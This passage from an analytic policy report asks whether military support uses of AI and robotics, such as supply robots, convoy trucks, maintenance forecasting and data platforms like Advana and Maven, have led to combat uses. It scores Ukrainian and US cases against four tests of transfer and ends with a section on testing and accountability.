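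The origin of the robot that carried the gun is just as unclear. The brigade's unmanned systems battalion announced the landing on Telegram, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine put armed robot on Russian-held ground. Naval drone was landing craft* (2026). The brigade's armed robots include the Liut, a reconnaissance and attack model with a 7.62-millimetre gun, and a TerMIT with a grenade launcher, according to Ukrinform's *Platoon commander explains how Ukraine's 123rd Territorial Defense Brigade adapts ground drones*. The calibre fits the Liut better, but the Wolly module could be mounted on another chassis. If the robot was a Liut, supply work contributed little to its platform. The boat is the more interesting carrier because it did a supply job when it delivered the armed robot.

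### The attack by 28 robots, November 2026

In early November 2026 Russian Telegram channels reported that Ukraine's Third Army Corps had sent 28 armed ground robots against Russian positions near Lyman, in the Donetsk region. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* gives the breakdown:

- 18 robots with two AT4 anti-tank launchers each;
- eight robots filled with explosives;
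- two robots with Mk 19 automatic grenade launchers.

The AT4 fires once, so each of the 18 had two shots. The Russian channels say their side repelled the attack, mostly with first-person-view drones and air-dropped bombs, according to the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal (2026). *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) also concluded that the Russian drones won this time. The information about both the number of robots and the outcome comes largely from Russian accounts. Russian channels have a motive to claim a victory, but less reason to invent an attack they describe as worrying.

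Failure wouldn't be surprising. A Ukrainian officer cited by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions ground robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. At that rate, only five or six of the 28 would have arrived. No Ukrainian infantry took part, so Ukraine lost machines but no lives in the attack.

The November assault used only robots, as earlier ones had, but on a larger scale. 24 Kanal calls it the first of its kind in history, which overlooks Khartiia's operation and at least one attack in the outlet's own list. In May 2026 the 100th Brigade used three robots, one as a decoy and another carrying 300 kilograms of explosives.

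The Third Army Corps also makes heavy use of supply robots, but nothing published shows that the 28 machines had carried cargo or that supply crews drove them. Supply work may matter here mainly because it requires large-scale production. An army that loses thousands of cargo robots a year needs factories that can replace them, and RoverTech says it can assemble up to 30 a day. Those factories make it easier to risk 28 robots in one attack.

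### From supply trucks to missile launchers

The United States is a better example of driving software moving from supply to weapons. In a leader-follower convoy, soldiers drive the first truck and software drives the ones behind it. Each follower receives the leader's route by radio, follows it at a set distance and uses its own sensors to detect obstacles. The US Army wanted such convoys so that fewer soldiers would be exposed to roadside bombs. In 2018 it hired Oshkosh, which makes its heavy supply trucks, and the software company Robotic Research to equip a batch of those trucks for leader-follower driving.

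Oshkosh also builds ROGUE-Fires, a truck without a cab that carries two anti-ship missiles for the Marine Corps. Marines can drive it with a handheld controller or have it follow a crewed vehicle. Robotic Research, now called Forterra, supplies its driving software. In a November 2020 test, a missile fired from the truck hit a target at sea. The launcher reached a Marine regiment in Hawaii four years later, when the Army's driverless supply trucks were still prototypes.

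The supply trucks and the launcher involve the same companies and have the same convoy function, and the supply contract came slightly earlier. It is less clear how much code they share, or whether the launcher had Robotic Research's software from the start. The crew and a separate fire-control system, not this software, choose which ship to attack.

The Army has also developed an uncrewed version of its HIMARS rocket launcher. The Army's ground-vehicle laboratory in Michigan, which led research on the supply convoys, also worked on the launcher. The laboratory could plausibly have reused the trucks' software, but its work on both projects doesn't prove that it did.

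It is also uncertain whether either launcher depended on supply work. The Marines could have used remote control alone, and crews already drive HIMARS. The Pentagon was also funding self-driving scout vehicles in the 1990s, long before the 2018 contracts, so some of the underlying methods had a combat purpose before anyone used them in a supply truck. The truck programme probably contributed practice with large military vehicles on military roads. That could have saved time, but estimating how much would require the contracts and software records.

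### Robot dogs with guns

People who argue that military support robots lead to weapons often cite four-legged robots. In 2021 Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida began using the Vision 60, a robot dog from the American company Ghost Robotics, to patrol the base. That October, a gun company showed the same model with a rifle mounted on it at an army trade fair in Washington. By 2024 US Marine special operations forces were evaluating a version with a remote-controlled gun, and the Army had taken an armed one to the Middle East to test against drones.

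The robot is the same, but the case is weak evidence about support roles. Patrolling a fence is surveillance, which this report doesn't count as support. The first patrols at Tyndall and the rifle at the trade fair were only months apart, and the gun makers could buy the robot whether or not the Air Force used it to guard a base.

Manufacturers have little control over how their robots are used after a sale, as robot dogs show. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other companies pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots. Ghost Robotics didn't sign, but the Chinese company Unitree did. Even so, in May 2024 Chinese soldiers displayed a rifle on a robot dog that closely resembled a Unitree model.

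### When weapons turn into supply equipment

Much of the evidence from Ukraine suggests that uncrewed weapons came before uncrewed cargo vehicles. Attack drones were in wide use by 2023, well before supply robots. Ukraine didn't organise specialised ground-robot staff until 2024, according to Ukrainska Pravda.

Guns were also part of the ground robot effort early on. In September 2023 the digital minister announced that ten units had received 25 Shablia gun turrets and five ground platforms, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian military receives 30 combat robots from Army of drones project* (2023). There were five turrets for every platform, so a shortage of turrets wasn't holding up armed robots. UNITED24's *People donate — robots fight* describes the first public fundraiser for ground robots by the government's donation platform. It covered combat robots, explosive and mine-laying robots,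 and supply and evacuation robots together, so officials evidently didn't plan to start with cargo and add weapons later.

Heavy bomber drones are the clearest case of a weapon later used for supply. Crews use these large multirotor aircraft to drop bombs at night, and because the drones can lift heavy loads, they can also drop water, food and ammunition to trenches. Dev.ua's *NRCs provide almost all frontline logistics* reports that units now divide deliveries between heavy drones and ground robots. Some early bombers were adapted from crop sprayers.

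Heavy bomber drones that had been adapted to deliver cargo have since been used to deliver weapons. In July 2026 a Russian video showed one carrying an explosive ground robot into action, with an unknown result. 24 Kanal reports that the Third Army Corps has developed this into a tactic called Griffon, which lands robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines.

Units also turn armed ground robots back into supply vehicles. By August 2026 Khartiia was so short of supply robots that it was converting machine-gun robots into cargo carriers, according to NV (2026). Mathematician said the unit had to give up some fire support missions as a result. An officer in another brigade said his unit's modular robots take about two hours to convert from assault to supply. The need for supply robots can therefore reduce the number of armed robots at the front, at least while robots are scarce.

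People have also moved from aerial drone units to supply units. Viktor Pavlov, who leads the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot school, told Koval that he spent 2022 building an aerial reconnaissance unit and training more than 40 drone operators in both reconnaissance and dropping payloads. He then used the same training and fundraising methods in a battalion that mostly does supply.

Automatic target guidance also grew from attack drones. Ukrainian companies developed modules that lock on to a target the pilot has chosen and steer the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming is often worst. A cargo robot's driving software instead detects the edges of a track and objects to avoid, and doesn't need to tell Russian vehicles from Ukrainian ones. Software that detects people so that a robot won't run them over could in principle help to find people to shoot, but there is no documented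 example of this in the Ukrainian cases.

### The four tests applied

The table shows how each case does on the tests of transfer. In the last two rows the weapon came first, so the tests run in reverse.

| Case | Same parts or people | Right order | Documented link | Difference made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khartiia's operation, 2024 | Yes, people | Unclear | Partly, from participants | Not shown |
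| 45-day robot, 2025 | Same brigade; few supply crews | Yes, for the brigade | Partly, from the commander | Possible, through the market for robots |
| Kinburn landing, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | No | Not shown |
| Attack by 28 robots, 2026 | Same corps; machines unknown | Yes, for the corps | No | Possible, through larger production |
| Cargo robots filled with explosives | Yes, the robot | Yes | Yes | Probably, for those attacks |
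| TerMIT with a weapon station | Yes, the robot | Probably, for robots armed after delivery | Yes, from the manufacturer | Doubtful, since other chassis exist |
| US supply trucks to Marine missile launcher | Yes, companies and function | Yes, narrowly | Yes for the supplier, unclear for the code | Possible |
| US supply trucks to Army rocket launcher | Same laboratory | Yes | Partly | Not shown |
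| Robot dogs | Yes, the robot | No, patrol is not support | Yes for the model, not for a shared programme | No |
| Bomber drones to cargo | Yes, the aircraft | Yes, weapon first | Yes | Probably |
| Khartiia's gun robots to cargo | Yes, the robot | Yes, weapon first | Yes, from the commander | Yes, during the shortage |

Only the explosive cargo robots come close to passing all four tests for the move from logistics to weapons that critics fear, and their conversion involved no AI. Among the cases where AI may have made that move, the Marine launcher is the best supported. The capability transferred was following another truck, which the weapons rules treat as driving until someone mounts a missile on the vehicle.

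## How offices, data and contracts move into combat use

An army's support work can lead to combat uses even when the army doesn't reuse a vehicle or any code. For example, a team that forecasts helicopter repairs can start working on targeting, and commanders can start using a data system built for accountants.

| What carries over | What goes in | What comes out | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
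| An organisation and its staff | People, money and permission to run support projects | A team that knows how to get AI built, approved and used | Staff lists, written changes of mission, budgets before and after |
| A data platform | Records from separate systems, such as payments, stocks and repairs | One place where other software can find them | Access logs or technical documents that show combat software reading the data |
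| A contract route | An agreed legal form and a supplier that has already passed the checks | Faster orders for other products | A combat order placed under the same agreement |
| Testing methods and trust | Test procedures and a record of working | Tests for the next system, or a willingness to skip them | A reused test plan, or an approval that cites the earlier system |

Armed forces rarely publish staff lists, access logs or test plans, so most of the evidence comes from budgets, contract notices and officials' statements. It is also harder to show that an office or contract made a difference than that a robot did, because a ministry that wants targeting software can usually set up another office or sign another contract.

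### The Joint AI Center's first projects

In June 2018 the Pentagon's leadership ordered its chief information officer to set up the Joint AI Center (JAIC). One of its first two projects forecast faults in H-60 helicopters, the family that includes the Black Hawk. The other applied AI to disaster relief for wildfires and hurricanes. Only the helicopter project was strictly a support project, because disaster relief helps civilians and doesn't sustain a force.

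The centre's first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, explained the choice to a Senate subcommittee in March 2019. He said the H-60 had enough data to train a model, the centre could measure the return on its investment, and the defence secretary wanted more aircraft fit to fly. Shanahan also wanted "early, demonstrable wins" that would give the centre credibility and reusable tools. The centre had 30 people at the time. Michael Brown, who ran the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, testified alongside him.

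Nand Mulchandani, who became acting director in June 2020, gave a similar explanation. According to Defense Daily, he said the centre had looked for low technical risk and a solid payoff. In a later interview with National Defense, he called the early work "starter AI projects" and said joint warfighting was the hardest problem the Pentagon could take on.

### The 2020 turn to warfighting

In July 2020 Mulchandani announced that the centre was giving "special focus" to joint warfighting, C4ISRNET (2020) reported. The early products were maturing, and the national defence strategy made military advantage over strategic competitors its priority. The new work included text analysis for people who assess potential targets, and software to sort incoming messages for fire support, which the centre was pursuing with the Marine Corps and the Army. Mulchandani said the flagship project, which he didn't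 name, would keep humans in full control.

Mulchandani said the centre was spending more on warfighting in fiscal 2020 than on its other five initiatives combined. The headline of FedScoop's *The vast majority of JAIC’s money is going toward warfighting* (2020) goes further than his statement, which means only that warfighting received more than half of the money for the six initiatives. The centre had also given the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton a five-year warfighting order worth up to $800 million, but Mulchandani acknowledged that this exceeded the centre's budget for the next few years, so it is a poor guide to spending.

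The centre's budget was growing. The Pentagon requested $208.8 million for fiscal 2020 and tentatively planned only $34.1 million for 2021, according to the Defense Information Systems Agency's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019). Congress provided $242 million for 2020, and the request for 2021 was $290 million, Inside Defense reported. Combat work may have attracted the extra money, but the $34.1 million may have been a placeholder, as budget figures for later years often are, and the $290 million covered running costs as well as research.

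The centre had planned the shift for more than a year. In March 2019, when the helicopter project had barely begun, Shanahan told the senators that the centre was already working out a large project for fiscal 2020 on operations against rival powers. By August he was calling it "AI for maneuver and fires" and expected it to be the year's biggest project, one that might include target development, according to JAIC's *Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan Media Briefing on AI-Related Initiatives* (2019). Shanahan had run Project Maven for two years before he took over the centre. The centre's leaders therefore meant it to work on both maintenance and combat, and began with maintenance, which was easier.

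It is less clear whether the helicopter project made the combat work possible. Mulchandani said the centre was in a stronger position because of what it had learned, which is believable, but Maven had already supplied software tools and templates for contracts and testing. No public document shows that the fire-support software uses any part of the helicopter model. Both kinds of work used text analysis, but the maintenance tool is unlikely to be the source of the text analysis for targeting. The centre announced that tool, which corrects codes in H-60 maintenance records by reading mechanics' free-text notes, in December 2020 (JAIC, 2020), five months after Mulchandani described the targeting work.

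Support work also continued after the centre turned towards warfighting. The centre renamed its maintenance initiative Joint Logistics and extended it to supply, according to JAIC's *Mission Ready*. A special operations aviation regiment was putting its AI models on the centre's shared platform so other forces could use them, according to JAIC's *The JCF and the Combatant Commands*. By February 2021 the centre was changing direction again, from warfighting towards data and tools for the whole military, as Munoz (2021) reported for Janes.

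### From the centre to the Super Intelligence Office

In 2022 the Pentagon merged the centre with other digital teams to form the Chief Digital and AI Office. The new office reported to the deputy defence secretary until August 2025, when the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, took control of it, according to Breaking Defense. By May 2026 its projects included agents for both office workflows and command systems such as Maven, as well as Swarm Forge, which deals with teams of people and machines, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

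In November 2026 it became the Super Intelligence Office. The name doesn't reflect any new technology, because President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Maven system is now part of the office and that the office's website names only two leaders, fewer than earlier versions listed. Such lists are among the few public records that could show who moved from support projects to combat projects.

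The known moves by top leaders went in the opposite direction, from Project Maven, which analysed drone video, to the Joint AI Center and its successor. The center's first director came from Maven. Cameron Stanley, who now heads the successor office, led Maven earlier in his career, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Taps Cameron Stanley to Lead Applied AI* (2026).

### From the accounts to the War Data Platform

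Advana (short for "advancing analytics") is a better example of a support tool that was later used in war. The Pentagon's finance staff created it because they struggled to get figures from business systems that couldn't exchange data. By 2021 it had more than 20,000 users in 42 organisations and held financial, medical, personnel and logistics data, according to ExecutiveGov. That year Booz Allen won a five-year, $647 million contract to expand it, and the platform soon moved to the new AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026).

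The Pentagon planned to spend up to $15 billion over ten years on follow-on contracts for Advana, then cancelled the plan in July 2025. The Department of War's memo *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), dated 9 January, split the programme into three parts, covering the audit, the remaining applications and the core data layer, which became the War Data Platform. The memo's reasons were that the structure had become too complex to make full use of AI in "warfighting, intelligence, and enterprise needs", and that the Pentagon wanted to pass its audit for fiscal 2028. In June the consulting firm Accenture Federal Services won an order worth up to $821 million over five years to connect the platform's data.

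By then the platform had been used in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Stanley said his office added "dozens of new feeds in real time" during the campaign, at the request of the military command. His statement is the clearest public link between a support platform and combat, but he didn't say which applications used the feeds or whether any of those applications selected targets.

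The feeds were also new, so payment records did not become target lists. The combat use relied on the existing ability to connect a source, put its data into a standard format and let other software read it. Some of the older data could also matter in combat. A commander planning a week of strikes needs stock records that show how many missiles are left and where they are.

Advana's contribution is in doubt. Benjamin Jensen, who runs a research programme at CSIS, asked why the Pentagon still had no integrated data for military operations after contracts that "add up to billions". A former senior defence official called the earlier programme a failure. Maven also predates the War Data Platform, so Maven's users must have got their data in other ways.

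The platform is still used for accounting. *Major changes to Pentagon's financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform* (Vincent, 2026) describes how the platform collects data from 70 important systems and uses Palantir's Foundry software to check each transaction. By then, the Pentagon had failed to get a clean audit eight times.

### Project Maven spread in the opposite direction

Project Maven began in 2017 as a way to find objects in drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Maven remained under the Pentagon's intelligence chief when the Joint AI Center opened, although the centre was meant to assist it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD’s New AI Center Ramps Up*.

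Maven's methods were put to other uses before the project itself moved. Shanahan told the senators in March 2019 that the centre was already using lessons and tools from Maven for wildfires and hurricanes. Software that finds vehicles in aerial images has much in common with software that finds flooded roads. DIU had run a public competition in 2018 for software that identifies objects in overhead images, and emergency staff used the winning program after Hurricane Florence. Here a tool for intelligence helped civilians, which is roughly the reverse of what critics fear.

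Besides analysing video, the current Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds, shows commanders a digital map of the battlefield, helps them select targets and matches targets with weapons, according to ArcaMax. Every American combatant command uses it, and NATO has bought a version. A Pentagon memo of 9 March 2026 ordered officials to make it a "program of record", a programme with its own stable funding, by the end of September.

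By then Maven was also doing support work, and it now handles logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other data analysis systems. Stanley has described this as deliberate policy. "What we did for warfighting, we have to do across the entire department," he said, according to GovCIO Media.

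Because Maven replaced existing systems, military staff could presumably have kept analysing that data without it. But the change makes support harder to separate from targeting. A logistics officer who checks fuel stocks in Maven uses the same program as an officer who approves air strikes, so anyone counting Maven's users can no longer assume they all work on operations.

### The Army's readiness platform and its supplier

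Army Vantage, a data platform supplied by Palantir, shows commanders whether units have enough trained people, among other things (GovConWire, 2024). In December 2024 the Army gave Palantir a follow-on contract worth up to $400.7 million without inviting other bidders, a year after a $115 million extension, according to GovConWire's *Palantir Secures $401M Follow-On Army Vantage Support Contract*.

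Palantir therefore supplies a readiness tool, part of the Pentagon's audit software and the main American targeting system. No public document shows that its success with readiness data won it the combat work. An official justification for a combat contract that cited Vantage's performance or its existing connections to Army data would be good evidence of this. Palantir became known for selling software to intelligence agencies, so its combat and intelligence work may well have helped it win Vantage.

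Booz Allen's contracts also do not fit the theory that support work leads to combat work, because the company won the $800 million warfighting order in 2020, before it won the large Advana contract in 2021.

General-purpose contract routes are harder to classify because they are open to both support work and weapons. DIU opened its first "commercial solutions opening", a simplified competition for commercial products, in June 2016. By March 2019 it had signed contracts with 103 companies, 43 of them new to the Pentagon, and was testing repair forecasts for the E-3 radar aircraft as well as software for strategic planning. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026) reports that Palantir won $27 million through such competitions in fiscal 2025, 40 percent of the unclassified total, mostly in one award from the Chief Digital and AI Office. A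 company that wins a contract this way learns how to sell to the Pentagon, whether it starts with a maintenance product or a weapon.

The U.S. Army says it combined more than 120 separate purchasing actions into one contract with Anduril, the weapons company that also makes the Army's prototype headsets. The contract is for "IT commercial solutions" and covers software, hardware, computing and support services. Someone searching procurement records by title would probably take it for office technology.

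### Ukraine's robot units

Ukraine's ground robots mostly do supply work, but the units that run them originated in combat. Brigades usually put their ground-robot companies inside battalions for unmanned systems, alongside aerial drones, according to the Modern War Institute. The battalions' repair workshops also adapt munitions for drones to carry, so the same dozen people can work on a cargo robot and on bombs in a single day.

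The 3rd Assault Brigade began using robots to supply troops and later added a separate armed company, NC13, while Khartiia combines supply and armed missions in one unit. Neither brigade has published the order that created its first ground-robot unit, which would show what the founders intended.

Training and online ordering both spread from combat units to supply. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robot school took its methods from aerial drone crews. Ukraine's points scheme began in 2024 as a reward for confirmed drone strikes, and the government extended it to supply missions late in 2025. The DELTA system was a battlefield map before units used it to plan deliveries. Ukraine could add supply missions quickly because its systems for recording and rewarding attacks already worked.

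### The four tests applied to institutions

In the last three rows the combat or intelligence use came first, so the tests run in reverse.

| Case | Same parts or people | Right order | Documented link | Difference made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AI Center, from helicopter repairs to warfighting | Yes, the office | Partly, since leaders planned combat work early | Yes, from its directors | Possible, through experience and credibility |
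| Advana to wartime data feeds | Yes, the platform | Yes | Yes, but the applications are unnamed | Possible |
| Army Vantage to Palantir's combat software | Only the supplier | Doubtful | No | Not shown |
| DIU's contract route | Yes, the type of competition | Unclear | No | Not shown |
| Ukrainian supply crews to armed robot units | Partly | Varies by brigade | Partly | Not shown |
| Maven to disaster relief | Yes, tools and director | Yes | Yes | Probably, by saving time |
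| Maven to logistics and budgeting | Yes, the platform | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, since other systems existed |
| Ukraine's points scheme, from strikes to supply | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

Advana comes closest to a transfer from support into combat. One way to check is to compare how long it took to connect a new data source to Maven before and after the War Data Platform became available. If the time fell from weeks to hours, work that began in accounting would have made a real difference to the war in Iran.

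### Whether safety checks carry over too

Shared institutions could also make weapons safer. If one office builds both maintenance and combat software, its testers and lawyers can work on both. An army could practise its testing on repair forecasts, where mistakes do less harm, before testing software that identifies people.

The Joint AI Center had the means to do this. In its 2019 budget document, the centre promised testing and security processes that it could repeat across projects. Its head of testing, Jane Pinelis, and its head of warfighting, Colonel Brad Boyd, appeared at the same press briefing in September 2020 (DVIDS, 2020). The centre also said that it considered its ethical principles at every step of development. These are signs of good intentions, but there is no public example of a test that delayed or changed one of its combat projects.

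Contracts can also include safety checks. Goussac and Boulanin point out that a contract sets out what a supplier has to prove and who is responsible for failures. They recommend that governments publish their expectations, including acceptable error rates and test procedures. A supplier that met these standards for one product would find it easier to meet them for the next.

The test procedure can stay much the same for combat use. Testers hold back some data from training, count the model's mistakes on it and repeat the test after each update. The test data have to be new, and the pass mark has to change because a false alert about a gearbox wastes a part, while a false match on a person can kill someone.

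People can come to trust a system for uses that its tests didn't cover. In September 2026 the War Data Platform received a clean opinion on its financial controls, according to Newsroom America. This kind of opinion means an auditor found that the controls behind the financial figures worked over a period of time. It doesn't show whether a battlefield sensor feed is accurate or up to date. Nobody is known to have used the opinion to justify a combat application, but an official choosing a data source could easily assume that "clean" applies to sensor data too.

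The Pentagon's March 2026 memo said that making Maven a formal programme would bring rigorous test standards and clear accountability. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing and closed a centre for protecting civilians, according to a Brennan Center report cited by Tom's Hardware (2026). Maven was also due to start sending out some intelligence reports that no person had worked on, which leaves fewer chances to catch a mistake before it reaches commanders.

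Steckler argues that the Pentagon should modernise its testing rather than gut it, partly because soldiers won't use AI they don't trust. An army that wants to field AI quickly therefore still has a reason to keep its testers. Someone also has to be accountable for the results, but in November the Pentagon wouldn't confirm who was running the Maven programme.
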